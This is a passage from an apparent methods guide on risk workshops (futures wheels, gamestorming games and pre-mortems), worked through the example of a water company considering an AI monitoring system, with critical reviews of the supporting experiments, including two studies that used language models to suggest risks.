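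The balance of good and bad consequences depends partly on which consequences are in the first ring. Participants in the forest study saw all five of the prepared first-ring consequences as negative, and 25% of the later consequences were desirable. In the apathy exercise, the first ring included a large public education campaign and more environmental leadership from companies, and 43% of all entries were desirable. The difference therefore does not show that apathy offers more opportunities than ageing forests.

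Repeated entries need the same caution. Bengston, Dockry and Shifley argue that a consequence that appears on several different paths may be more robust and more likely to occur, and several real paths to an event do make it more likely. But the researchers had already written one of the most common themes in their study, reduced resilience to disturbance, in the first ring. The participants also shared a profession, so some repetition may only reflect foresters' existing worries.

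### Comparing the wheel with an ordinary list

Schreier made a rough comparison when he taught the Implications Wheel to 25 MBA students at Marquette University. Before they learned the method, he gave them 30 minutes to list what might happen if demographic trends in the workforce continued. They wrote 312 consequences, including duplicates, of which 86% were first-order, 12% second-order and 2% third-order. Many students stopped after fewer than ten, and hardly anyone used the full half hour. When they explored the same topic with the wheel, they identified more than 600 consequences, most of them second- or third-order.

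The result suggests that people asked for consequences rarely go past the first step unless prompted. It does not show that the wheel produces better ideas, because the students used it after they had already thought about the topic, they had learned a method that requires later steps, and nobody compared the quality of the two sets. Schreier says that the project was not meant to compare the wheel with more traditional methods. A fairer test would give half the students the wheel, and the other half the same time and a plain instruction to ask "and then what?" after every item.

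In the tourism study mentioned earlier, Benckendorff set out to evaluate the method itself. Each of his three groups had eight to eleven students and academics, who first rated 62 trends for importance and certainty. They then built wheels from the trends they considered important but uncertain, because decision makers can already plan for the certain ones. If the water company had more than one change to consider, it could use the same test to choose which to put at the centre of a wheel.

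The strengths he lists include that people understand the method quickly, that a session takes under three hours, and that nobody has to transcribe a recording afterwards. The weaknesses he lists are information overload, slow analysis, a higher cost per participant and speculative results. He found that the results agreed with earlier work on the future of tourism and added several new insights. His account is evidence that the method is practical. Agreement with earlier work is only weak evidence of accuracy, since the participants knew the field and probably shared its assumptions.

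### Checking a wheel against events

None of the researchers in these studies later checked which consequences had happened. Bengston, Dockry and Shifley consider it difficult, if not impossible, to assess the reliability and validity of a wheel's entries, and they compare wheels to focus groups in this respect.

It is difficult to check a wheel's entries against later events. Forests change over decades. A warning can also prevent the event it describes, so if the water company introduces manual drills and its operators keep their skills, a correct entry will look like a false alarm. Wheels also often contain opposite predictions. The 2018 study included both rising and falling timber values, and both more and fewer wildfires, so an analyst looking back could always find an entry that came true.

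The water company could still partly check the shorter chains by keeping a dated copy of its wheels and, three years after the system starts, counting how many of the entries due by then have happened. It should exclude entries it acted to prevent. If entries with a likelihood of 7 or more happened no more often than those with 3 or less, the scores were not worth the time. The company should also list the serious surprises that appeared on no wheel. This list matters more than the count, because the company held the workshop to find neglected risks.

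### Probability along a chain

A likelihood score can mislead even when the group judged carefully. In the water company's chain, the night-shift cut leads to lost practice in manual control, which leads to a supply interruption. Suppose the group could put the probability of each link over the ten years at 0.7. That is the chance of the cut if the company buys the system, of lost practice if the company makes the cut, and of at least one interruption during an outage if the operators are out of practice.

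The probability of the whole chain, given the purchase, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. Two more steps, each with the same probability, would lower it to 0.17. This arithmetic supports Bengston's advice to stop at the third ring because later consequences become too tenuous.

The event at the centre of the wheel also has a probability. If there is an even chance that the board will buy the system, the probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.34, or 0.17. An insurer estimating the company's future losses would use this figure. The board needs the 0.34, because it is deciding whether to buy and wants to know what would follow if it did. It should also compare that figure with the probability of such an interruption without the system, since the purchase accounts only for the difference.

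A second path raises the probability of an interruption. If the chain in which a misread sensor drains a reservoir also has a probability of 0.34 and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one chain causes an interruption is 1 − (0.66 × 0.66), or about 0.56.

The increase is smaller when paths share a cause, as they often do. The night-shift cut could also lead to an interruption if the lone operator fell ill and nobody answered an alert. If every link has a probability of 0.7 and the two paths are independent after the cut, the combined chance is 0.52. A low figure for one chain therefore does not justify dismissing the event at its end. For important consequences, Bengston also recommends the cross-impact method, in which analysts estimate how one event would change the chances of the others.

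The scale defines only its midpoint, as 50/50, so reading a score of 7 as 70% is no substitute for the estimates. A 1 could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, which are very different risks for a water supply. The scale also sets no time period, so "likely" may mean likely this year to one participant and likely within the contract period to another.

The bigger ambiguity is whether a likelihood score assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In the apathy exercise, the spread of apathy to other countries scores 4, while "climate change ravages coastal cities", two steps further out on the same branch, scores 8. The scorers may have meant that the damage is likely once the earlier steps have happened, or that it is likely in any case. The difference matters because a manager could reduce the risk by preventing the earlier step only if that chain of steps is the main cause.

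In the water company's table, the supply interruption scores 7, or "fairly likely" on the scale. If the group scored it assuming that practice had already been lost, the chance of an interruption along that path is the 0.34 calculated above. The facilitator should tell everyone to score each entry as if the one before it had happened, and the risk manager should write that rule on any summary that contains the scores.

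### Wheels that draw on language models

In the two 2026 experiments mentioned earlier, language models supplied material for futures wheels that people built. Zhou and colleagues had a model write the starting list of risks for a companion chatbot. They began with a short list of stakeholders, such as developers and regulators, and had the model play each one in turn and suggest others. They then linked the simulated stakeholders in a network, in which each one read the risks of certain others before adding its own. They favoured risks from stakeholders who connected separate parts of the network, such as a parent or a pharmacist.

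The six teams that started from this list averaged 21.1 risks, and the five that started from practitioners' risks averaged 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring. They differed in the second ring, with 8.7 against 5.2, and the third, with 7.2 against 5.2. The teams that started from practitioners' risks raised more risks than the others in only one category, privacy and security.

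These wheels were much smaller than the Forest Service ones, whose participants aimed for five entries per branch. There were eleven teams of three or four people, so one talkative team could noticeably shift an average. The researchers counted and classified the teams' risks, so the result shows that people listed more risks, on different subjects, but not that the extra risks were sound.

Five outside experts rated the model-generated risks for qualities such as plausibility, severity and novelty, and the network scored higher overall than a single model asked to act as an expert (4.05 against 3.29 out of 5). But the comparison covered only risks that matched something the practitioners had already written, so the model got no credit for risks that no practitioner had thought of. The models matched only 44% of the practitioners' 244 risks.

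Govers and colleagues let teams call on an AI model, GPT-4.1, for hints, extra consequences and examples of real incidents while they worked. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. For the companion chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more benefits, risks and countermeasures than teams without it. Most of the increase was in benefits and countermeasures, while the number of risks rose only from 80 to 96. Five people, who did not need to have attended the workshop, rated each item. They found the risks from teams with AI more plausible, more probable and more severe, but no more novel.

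For the kidney-allocation system, the teams with AI listed 46 risks and the others 42, with little difference in quality apart from a higher score for risks specific to that system. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI often. They did not need medical knowledge, so they may have missed errors that a transplant doctor would notice. There was also only one workshop for each combination of method, topic and AI use, and the published averages combine futures wheels with other methods, so they do not show what AI adds to a futures wheel.

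The two experiments' results seem to conflict on what models are good at. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's list led people to consider wider social harms, whereas Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, which mostly concerned the model's own limits. This may be because one experiment used a network of simulated stakeholders and the other a single assistant. The experiments are not fully independent, since the practitioners' risks in Zhou and colleagues' experiment came from workshops that Govers and colleagues ran.

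A participant in the second experiment said that when the team used the tool under time pressure, its members became "less critical of what the tool said". The water company's groups would be most rushed in the third ring, so the risk manager should keep the model for afterwards. Each group will leave 15 second-order consequences undeveloped, and a model could suggest what might follow from each. The manager could mix those suggestions with the groups' own notes, remove any sign of where they came from, and ask two operators and an engineer to score them all. If these people, who know the control room, scored the model's entries as highly as the groups' notes, that would be better evidence for this company than ratings from outside experts.

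## Running gamestorming exercises to find and sort risks

In a futures wheel, a group works outwards from one change to its consequences. The method is less useful for tracing a risk back to its causes or for cutting many sticky notes down to a list short enough for a board to read. Gamestorming exercises suit both jobs, and some also bring out worries that nobody would have reached with a wheel.

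The word "gamestorming" comes from a book that Dave Gray, Sunni Brown and James Macanufo published in July 2010. It contains more than 80 games, according to the publisher's page, O'Reilly's *Gamestorming*. A game in their sense has a goal, rules, a clear beginning and end, and usually some objects that hold information, such as cards or sticky notes. The players mostly share the goal instead of competing for it, and they must take part willingly. "It's not a game if people are forced to play," they write in their first chapter, O'Reilly's *What Is a Game?*. Staff sent to a risk workshop by their managers may not be entirely willing, so a facilitator should at least let people sit out an exercise.

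In the Dutch edition of *Gamestorming*, Gray, Brown and Macanufo (2024) compare themselves to the Brothers Grimm because they collected methods that consultants and companies, many in Silicon Valley, had passed around and altered for decades. They could not trace where some of these methods began. A game's inclusion in the book therefore shows that practitioners liked it, but not that anyone had tested it.

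The second edition, *Gamestorming 2.0* by Gray and Brown (2025), came out in July 2025 without Macanufo as a co-author. It has three new chapters and 95 games, according to getAbstract's *Gamestorming 2.0* (2026). In their newsletter, Gamestorming, they had promised material on virtual sessions, design canvases and teamwork. They also released a draft chapter on planning a whole workshop under seven headings: purpose, people, process, product, preparation, practical concerns and pitfalls. In the first edition, this checklist was one of many games.

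### Opening, exploring and closing

Gray and his co-authors divide a game, or a whole workshop, into three phases. In the opening phase, people produce as many different ideas as they can. In the exploring phase, they sort the ideas, look for patterns and leave room for unexpected findings. In the closing phase, they judge the ideas critically and choose what to do next. A one-day workshop can open in the morning and close in the afternoon, and each game within it also has its own opening and closing.

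*Gamestorming* warns against opening and closing at once, on the grounds that people cannot be creative and critical at the same time. Suppose an operator at the water company writes "nobody answers the alert at 3 a.m." and a manager replies that the on-call procedure covers it. The manager may be right, but the operator now has to defend one note instead of writing more, and everyone else sees that a note can start an argument.

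The experiments on fear of evaluation partly support this advice, but none of them tested the authors' claim that one person cannot invent and criticise at the same time.

Gamestorming also calls for optimism and no scepticism in the opening phase. A risk workshop needs an exception, because the company has invited people to be sceptical about the AI system. The facilitator can tell participants to doubt the plan as much as they like but not to criticise one another's notes until later.

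A group can also open a subject and never close it, which leaves people feeling that they have raised many problems nobody plans to address. When a group tries to close and cannot, Gray and Brown advise looking for the fault in the earlier phases. If every note is a version of "the AI fails", voting won't produce a useful list, and the group needs ten more minutes of writing.

The table lists seven games that suit the water company's purpose, with the number of players that Gray and colleagues recommend for each. They treat four of them (Post-Up, Affinity Map, Dot Voting and Forced Ranking) as basic games that work in many settings, so for these the table shows the phase in which the water company would use them. Their opening games also include the pre-mortem.

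| Game | Phase | Players | What the group has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Up | Opening | 1 to 50 | Notes with one risk on each |
| Brainwriting | Opening | 5 to 15 | Cards that each hold several linked risks |
| Anti-Problem | Opening | 5 to 20, in threes or fours | A list of ways to cause the failure |
| Affinity Map | Exploring | Up to 20 | Named groups of notes |
| 5 Whys | Exploring | 5 to 10 | Chains of causes behind one risk |
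| Dot Voting | Closing | At least 3 | Risks in order of votes |
| Forced Ranking | Closing | 3 to 10 | About ten risks in strict order |

A group of six fits every range. The figures come from the authors' practice, like most of those in the foresight guides.

### Collecting risks in writing

Post-Up takes 10 to 60 minutes. The facilitator writes a question on a whiteboard, such as "What could go wrong in the control room once the supplier's system is running?" Each person answers alone and in silence, writing one idea on each sticky note so that the group can move the ideas around later. When the time is up, people take turns reading out their notes and sticking them on the board. Anyone who has had a new idea in the meantime can add it.

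This game has the best experimental support of the seven because people write alone before they hear anyone else, as members of a nominal group do. There is less support for having people read their notes aloud. Doing so shows everybody who wrote what, so the water company's facilitators should read out the notes themselves, without names.

Brainwriting takes 30 to 45 minutes. Each person writes one idea on a card and passes it to the right. The next person reads the card, adds a related idea or extends the one already there, and passes it on. The cards keep moving until each holds several ideas. Volunteers then help put the cards on the wall, people draw stars beside the ideas they think are best, and the group discusses the result.

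This game could help the water company find risks that combine several events. One person writes "the data link drops", the next adds "on a night with one operator", and a third adds "in a week of heavy demand". In Post-Up, these would end up on three separate notes.

Brainwriting is unlikely to give a group of six a longer list of risks, because reading one another's ideas did not increase the output of small groups that brainstormed by computer. Those experiments did not test whether reading others' ideas helps people combine risks.

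When people pass cards to the right, each reader also knows who wrote the last entry. Gray and colleagues suggest a variation that hides the author better, in which people fold their sheets into paper aeroplanes and throw them across the room.

### The Anti-Problem

In the Anti-Problem, people try to solve the opposite of their real problem. Gray and colleagues intend it for teams that have run out of ideas, and their example is a company that wants more sales and asks how to stop customers from buying. They based the game on "Reverse It", an activity by the designer Donna Spencer. It takes 30 to 45 minutes:

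1. Before the session, the facilitator chooses the problem and turns it round. The more extreme the opposite, the better.
2. The group splits into threes or fours.
3. Each small group spends 10 to 15 minutes listing or drawing ways to bring about the opposite. Speed and quantity matter, and there are no wrong answers. (SessionLab's *The Anti-Problem*, an English version on a workshop-planning site, allows 15 to 20 minutes.)
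4. The small groups show one another their results.
5. Everyone discusses what they have noticed.

The water company wants its operators to hear about faults quickly, so one group of three could ask, "How could we make sure a serious fault goes unnoticed all night?" They might propose sending every alert to a phone nobody carries, setting off 400 false alerts an hour until the operator mutes them, or letting the supplier change the alert settings without telling anyone.

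For risk work, the facilitator should read out each proposal and ask, "Do we do this already, or would the new system lead us to do it?" If the proposal is to mute the alerts, an operator may say that the night shift muted a noisy pump alarm last winter. The group then writes a risk in the normal way: "Operators mute alerts because too many are false, and miss a real one." Gray and colleagues warn that teams sometimes discover in this game that a solution they favoured would make the problem worse, which is a good result in a risk workshop.

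The wording of the question leads people to think of deliberate acts, so they may overlook slow decline. The second group of three could therefore consider a longer timescale and ask, "How could we make sure that in ten years nobody here can run the works by hand?" Possible answers are letting experienced operators retire before their replacements arrive and cancelling practice on busy nights, both of which the company could easily do without meaning to.

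No experiment with this game supports its use for finding risks. It takes a group half an hour, and the authors do not expect that to solve a complex problem. The facilitator should collect the sheets afterwards, since an attacker could use a list of ways to disable a water supply's monitoring.

### Grouping the notes with an Affinity Map

By this stage a group may have 50 or 60 notes on the wall. An Affinity Map sorts them by what they have in common. The Japanese anthropologist Jiro Kawakita devised it in the 1960s, and some facilitators still call it the KJ method. Gray and colleagues allow up to 90 minutes, including the writing:

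1. The facilitator poses a question that will draw at least 20 answers, and people write notes in silence for ten minutes. A group that has just played Post-Up can skip this step.
2. Everyone puts the notes where all can see them, then moves related notes into columns or clusters. Nobody names the clusters yet.
3. Notes that fit nowhere go into a "parking lot" at the side.
4. Repeated notes stay on the wall, because they show how many people had the same thought.
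5. The group names each cluster. If people cannot agree between two names, the facilitator writes both.

Participants name the groups after sorting the notes because early names send people back to familiar categories. If the facilitator begins with "IT", "Operations" and "Finance", participants will sort the notes by department, and the company will learn little beyond which department each worry belongs to. If they sort first, "the operator cannot reach the supplier at night" may end up beside "the contract gives no response time", which shows that an operator and a lawyer have described the same problem.

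Gray and colleagues suggest an optional second round, in which the group sorts the same notes again by similarities it missed the first time. The water company could sort first by subject and then by cause. It might find that the smaller night shift contributes to several risks from different clusters, and that a single decision could reduce them all.

Notes in the parking lot are worth rereading before the group moves on, because a risk that fits no category may be one the company doesn't usually consider. This advice follows from the purpose of a risk workshop. The rule about naming clusters last comes from the authors' experience.

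### Tracing causes with 5 Whys

Gray and colleagues base this game on one by the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda. Each player numbers five sticky notes from 1 to 5. The facilitator writes one problem for everyone to see, and players write on the first note why it is a problem, on the second why the first answer is true, and so on to the fifth. Each player posts their notes in a column. The group compares the columns and agrees on a final one, which a volunteer writes out.

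The first question needs rewording for risk work. If someone asks why "nobody answers the alert" is a problem, the natural answer is "because homes lose water", and that is a consequence. "Why could this happen?" leads towards causes. One operator's column might read:

1. The only operator was away from the desk.
2. Someone has to walk to the pump house to reset a valve.
3. The remote reset has not worked since spring.
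4. The maintenance team gave the repair a low priority.
5. The team assumes that two people are on shift at night.

The fifth answer shows that cutting the night shift would undermine an assumption in the company's maintenance plan. The third is useful too, because the company could repair the reset next week. This is why the authors ask players to write the first answer that occurs to them at each step instead of jumping to what they think is the root cause. They also treat five as a starting number and tell facilitators to keep asking until the answers become useful.

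A single column can mislead, because most events have several causes. If every question had two reasonable answers, five questions would give 32 chains, and the final column would show only one of them. The water company should photograph all six players' columns before the group combines them.

The answers are also guesses, because a team cannot inspect a failure that has not happened the way it can examine the pipe when it asks five whys about a burst main. Players can mark each note "know" or "think", and the risk manager can check some of the "think" notes afterwards, for example by phoning someone to find out whether the remote reset works.

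### Dot Voting and its faults

Dot Voting is a quick way for a group to choose among many ideas. Each person gets five dots, either stickers or pen marks, to place beside the items they care about most. Everybody votes at once and may put several dots on one item. The group then counts the dots, ranks the items and discusses the order. Gray and colleagues also suggest looking again at items with no votes, in case people have dropped them without good reason. The game needs at least three players, and SessionLab's *Dot Voting* lists a duration of 5 to 15 minutes.

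**Visible dots influence later voters.** Tufts University's *Dot Voting* recommends the method because equal votes remove differences in power, but an operator who hesitates can still see where the operations director has put her dots. Having everyone vote at the same time reduces this influence but doesn't remove it, because people take a minute or two to place their dots and the slowest see nearly the whole result.

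*Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* found that opinion polls have a bandwagon effect, meaning that people move towards the view a poll shows to be popular. The comparison with a workshop is loose, because people voting in a workshop sit beside the other voters and may work for them, which probably makes the pressure greater.

Private voting removes this influence. The facilitator numbers the risks, each person ticks five numbers on a printed slip, and the facilitator counts the slips before putting any dots on the wall. *Dot voting*, by the US government digital team 18F, advises voting on paper when members of a group do not yet trust one another, and says that this takes a few extra minutes. The water company should always vote privately, because its groups include managers and people from departments they run.

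Similar items split the vote. Suppose that in a dot vote, "operators forget manual control", "nobody can run the works by hand" and "the company stops its drills" get four dots each, and "the supplier raises its price" gets six. The price rise ranks first, although the loss of skills has twice as many dots in total. Before voting, the group should combine notes that describe the same risk and write on the combined note how many people raised it.

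Combining too many notes makes the votes hard to interpret. If a note says "staffing", people worried about sickness, retirement and recruitment will all put dots on it, and nobody will know afterwards which risk the group chose. Notes belong together if one description of the event would satisfy everyone who wrote them.

**Too many items spread the dots thinly.** Washington State's *Dot voting* advises keeping the list under 20 items. Queensland Government's *Dot voting* suggests five dots for 20 options and two for eight, or about one for every four. A wall of 60 notes is far above the limit, and cutting it by discussion would let the most talkative person decide what goes to the vote. Instead, each of the six people could privately nominate three risks, which would give a list of at most 18 and still let a risk that only one person understands reach the vote.

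With 30 dots on 18 risks, the average is fewer than two per risk, so anyone who puts all five dots on one risk will probably send it to the top. Gray and colleagues allow this so that people can show strong preferences, and an operator's strong preference may reflect knowledge of the risk. The water company can instead limit everyone to one dot per risk, so that the count shows how many people are concerned, and then ask each person which of their five chosen risks worries them most.

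**Dot voting shows which risks concern people most, not which are most probable.** Without a stated question, some people will vote for the most harmful risk, some for the most likely and some for whatever affects their own department. Segar (2015), in *Dot voting*, recommends the method for exploring and prioritising ideas, not for choosing a specific action. The water company could therefore ask, "Which of these should we investigate first?" and keep all the other risks on the list. The group should also check whether the result favours familiar risks, as 18F advises.

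### Forced Ranking

In Forced Ranking, players put every item in order, with no ties. The exercise takes 3 to 10 players 30 to 60 minutes and works best with about ten items, so a group would use it after a vote has shortened the list. The facilitator states one clear criterion, such as "greatest harm to customers if it happened". Each player then ranks the items alone, giving 1 to the most important. The facilitator adds up the ranks, and the item with the lowest total comes first.

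Gray and colleagues advise ranking separately for each criterion, because people find it hard to judge two things at once. The water company might rank its ten risks once by harm and once by how soon it would have to act. Gray and colleagues would then combine the scores, but for a risk assessment it is better to keep the two lists apart. A severe risk that is still years away and a mild one that arrives next month could get the same total and need different responses.

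Totals also hide disagreement. If three of the six people rank the loss of operators' skills first out of ten and the other three rank it last, its total is 33. A risk that everyone ranks fifth or sixth can also total 33. The facilitator should show the individual ranks and ask the people who gave the highest and lowest to explain their reasons.

Ranks also don't show how much more serious one risk is than the next. Contaminated water could rank first and a late invoice second. To show these gaps, Gray and Brown's $100 Test has a group of three to five people divide an imaginary $100 among the items and record the reasons. The group might put $70 on one risk and $5 on the next. But they have to agree on the amounts through discussion, which gives confident speakers more influence than they have in a private ranking.

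Participants can rank risks individually without meeting, so the water company could email them the ten risks a few days later and use the workshop time for something else.

### A 90-minute sequence for six people

The workshop timetable gives gamestorming 45 minutes, which is too short for the full sequence. The risk manager could run a 90-minute version the week before with six people who did not get a place at the workshop, one from each category. This would add their risks to the company's list and give the facilitators their trial run.

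| Minutes | Game | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Post-Up | Ten minutes of silent writing, then the facilitator reads out the notes |
| 15–45 | Anti-Problem | Two groups of three list ways to cause a failure for ten minutes, share them for ten and rewrite them as risks for ten |
| 45–60 | Affinity Map | Everyone sorts the notes, combines repeats and names the clusters |
| 60–75 | 5 Whys | Five minutes of writing about one risk, then ten comparing the columns |
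| 75–90 | Dot Voting | Each person nominates three risks and votes on paper, then the group checks the risks with no votes |

Time is tightest in the Affinity Map. If the first two games produce 60 notes, the group has 15 seconds for each, so people should all move notes at once and talk only when they disagree. The 5 Whys comes before the vote because it can reveal new risks, which people can then nominate. The group should use it on a risk whose cause they disagree about, since they would waste the 15 minutes on a cause everybody already knows.

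Each game uses the notes from the one before, so the facilitator has to plan enough space for them. The draft Gamestorming chapter gives the example of an online board with room for 20 notes when each group is likely to write 100. It also recommends writing out the instructions in advance, rehearsing them, and explaining one step at a time. If the facilitator explains all five games at the start, they will have to explain the last four again.

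Each group starts the exercises with the risks its members wrote in silence at 9.50. It can spend 20 of its 45 minutes on the Anti-Problem and 25 on an Affinity Map that includes those notes. After the pre-mortem, each group puts forward four risks, so the ballot for the private vote at 15.55 has at most 16, and fewer if two groups choose the same one.

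## Running a pre-mortem

After the gamestorming exercises, the water company's groups have 45 minutes for a pre-mortem. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, devised the method for project teams. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) compares it with a medical post-mortem, which comes too late to help the patient. In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for the causes while there is still time to change the plan.

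A pre-mortem is meant to bring out doubts that people have but keep to themselves. According to McKinsey Quarterly, a team is typically most harmonious at the start of a project, which makes it an awkward time to object. McDermott (2023) describes a masterclass in which Klein showed the audience a flawed plan and simply asked for comments, and nobody spoke.

### The procedure

These steps combine Klein's article with the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of his 2003 book for US weather staff:

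1. Someone who knows the plan explains it to the team.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the weather service's version, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but not its cause.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out as impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They go round until the lists are empty, and someone records everything where all can see it.
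5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three reasons that worry it most, and arranges another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list for early signs of trouble.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by contractors at US nuclear sites, adds a vote that Klein's article doesn't include. Each person puts three sticky notes on the risks that concern them most.

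The weather service allows about an hour for a pre-mortem, including three minutes for writing. The nuclear contractors' sessions averaged three hours, partly because the teams also worked out a response to every risk. Their silent writing can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator ends it when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing.

Facilitators should not set a quota of reasons for failure. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure in an exam. The effect of listing them depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Someone who struggles to find a twelfth reason for failure could conclude that failure is unlikely.

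None of these guides gives an ideal group size. Four to six is a reasonable choice because the main experiment on risk identification used teams of that size. The nuclear contractors also invite a "wild card", a person with broad experience from outside the project, who is likely to question the team's assumptions. For people who can't meet in person, *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)* (2025) describes an online version. Five participants typed reasons into their own tabs of a shared spreadsheet, then read one another's tabs and added to them.

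The contractors hold the session once the team knows enough about the project to criticise it, but before it commits to steps it cannot reverse. Early on, people also feel less guilty about naming risks, because doing so is less likely to sound like criticism of a colleague. Koller and Lovallo place the pre-mortem after the decision to go ahead, and say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run it.

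### Prospective hindsight and the 30% claim

Klein explains the method through prospective hindsight, imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. People who ask what might go wrong still unconsciously assume that the plan will work, which limits what they look for. Once they accept as fact that the plan has failed, they have to find the cause. Assuming failure also protects them socially, because explaining a failure the leader has announced is not an attack on the plan.

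In experiments from 1975, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely, even when the report was false, and were largely unaware of the effect. A pre-mortem deliberately uses a similar effect to make people think harder about causes, so a group that has just spent half an hour explaining a disaster is badly placed to judge how likely it is. The water company should wait a few days before collecting likelihood ratings.

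Klein supports the method with one study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study measured the number of reasons people gave. Those who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the word "correctly".

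Other writers have changed the claim further. The nuclear contractors cite it as evidence that a pre-mortem improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (2026), a study in health clinics, says a pre-mortem identifies future outcomes 30% more accurately, which would make it a forecasting method.

If each person comes up with 30% more reasons, the group's total gain is smaller than 30%. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular risk, and a pre-mortem raises it to 13%. The chance that at least one of six people working independently thinks of it rises from 47% to 57%. Among 24 people, it rises only from 92% to 96%. The gain is therefore most useful for small groups and for rare ideas.

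### Later experiments

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) describes an early test of the whole method. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under one of five conditions. The pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence then recovered when students proposed solutions, most of all among those who had done the pre-mortem.

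Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students judge a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem alone or in a group, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. That sample is too small to show that the two methods work equally well.

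The most relevant test for risk assessment is Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which measured the risks that teams found. Collins describes the set-up, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more "black swans", the serious risks that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario.

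The experiment shows that the pre-mortem as a whole beat brainstorming, but not which part of it caused the improvement. If the pre-mortem teams followed Klein's procedure, their members wrote alone before they spoke, which could have lengthened their lists whatever the question. A fairer comparison would have all the teams write silently, with some listing what might go wrong and others imagining that the plan had failed and listing the reasons.

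Evidence from real projects is plentiful but less controlled. The nuclear contractors reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Each produced between 11 and 60 risks, for a total of 1,232. Of the 425 risks that reached the registers of the projects they followed, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortem and the rest from later reviews of each part of the project. But the pre-mortem always came first, so teams found the obvious risks there and only the remaining ones in later reviews. The contractors recommend doing both. Even so, a half-day session that finds most of the risks in a register is a good use of a team's time.

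### Objections

A longer list of reasons may just contain more bad ones. The torpedo experiment is the best evidence against this, because its judges counted only risks that scored well for both plausibility and creativity. Most workshops don't check plausibility, though. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who use pre-mortems on national security strategies, have participants judge which failures are at all likely before suggesting changes. In a risk assessment, it is safer to keep the unlikely failures too and judge their likelihood during the analysis.

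Lowering a team's confidence does not necessarily make it more accurate. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) defines people as well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. Suppose projects like the water company's succeed 60% of the time. A fall in confidence from 90% to 70% would make a team's estimate more accurate, but a fall from 60% to 40% would make it less accurate. The experiments with the lockdown and password plans measured confidence but not whether the plans would have worked, so they don't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

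Advocates can reply that most teams resemble the one that started at 90%. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of several hundred studies in which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. It also reports that calibration training made some underconfident intelligence analysts even less confident. A partial remedy is to look for errors in both directions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, does this by prompting a model to explain why the consensus forecast was far too high and then why it was far too low. The water company's equivalent would be a second pre-mortem in which the board rejected the system and that decision was the disaster.

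Pre-mortems can also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. A pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team with a project manager who has to revise the plan may do better. Whenever someone blames an outsider, the facilitator can still ask what the company did that left it exposed. "The supplier went bankrupt" then becomes "we had no way of monitoring the works without the supplier".

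A pre-mortem may also come too late, because a team that holds it after the decision, as Koller and Lovallo advise, can alter the plan but is not meant to stop it. They see this as an advantage, since people speak more freely when nobody can accuse them of trying to kill the project. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), similarly guessed that a pre-mortem would seldom make anyone abandon a plan about to be adopted, but would usually improve it with little effort.

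That is a weak answer if the plan should be abandoned. The water company avoids the problem by holding its pre-mortem before the board decides. This gives up some of the safety that Koller and Lovallo describe, because an operator's reason could now stop a director's project. Reading the reasons out without names restores part of that safety.

### The water company's pre-mortem

The groups need a plan to criticise, and the one-page description of the system is not enough, so the risk manager adds a timetable. The supplier's system runs alongside the operators from January to March, operators have two half-days of training, and the system takes over monitoring on 1 April.

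Each facilitator spends five minutes on the plan and then says: "It is three years from now. The company has scrapped the system, and the people who worked on it no longer speak to one another." The statement doesn't mention a loss of water, because that would lead everyone to look for outages. The group then spends five minutes writing, 15 collecting reasons, five voting privately and 15 changing the plan.

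Klein has the project manager read first, which can show everyone else that criticism is welcome. It can also set a timid standard if the manager's reason is mild. The water company's facilitators instead collect the sheets and read one reason from each in turn. One group might produce these:

| Reason for the failure | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The trial ran in winter, so the system first met a heatwave when it was already in charge | Operators keep watching every reading through the first summer |
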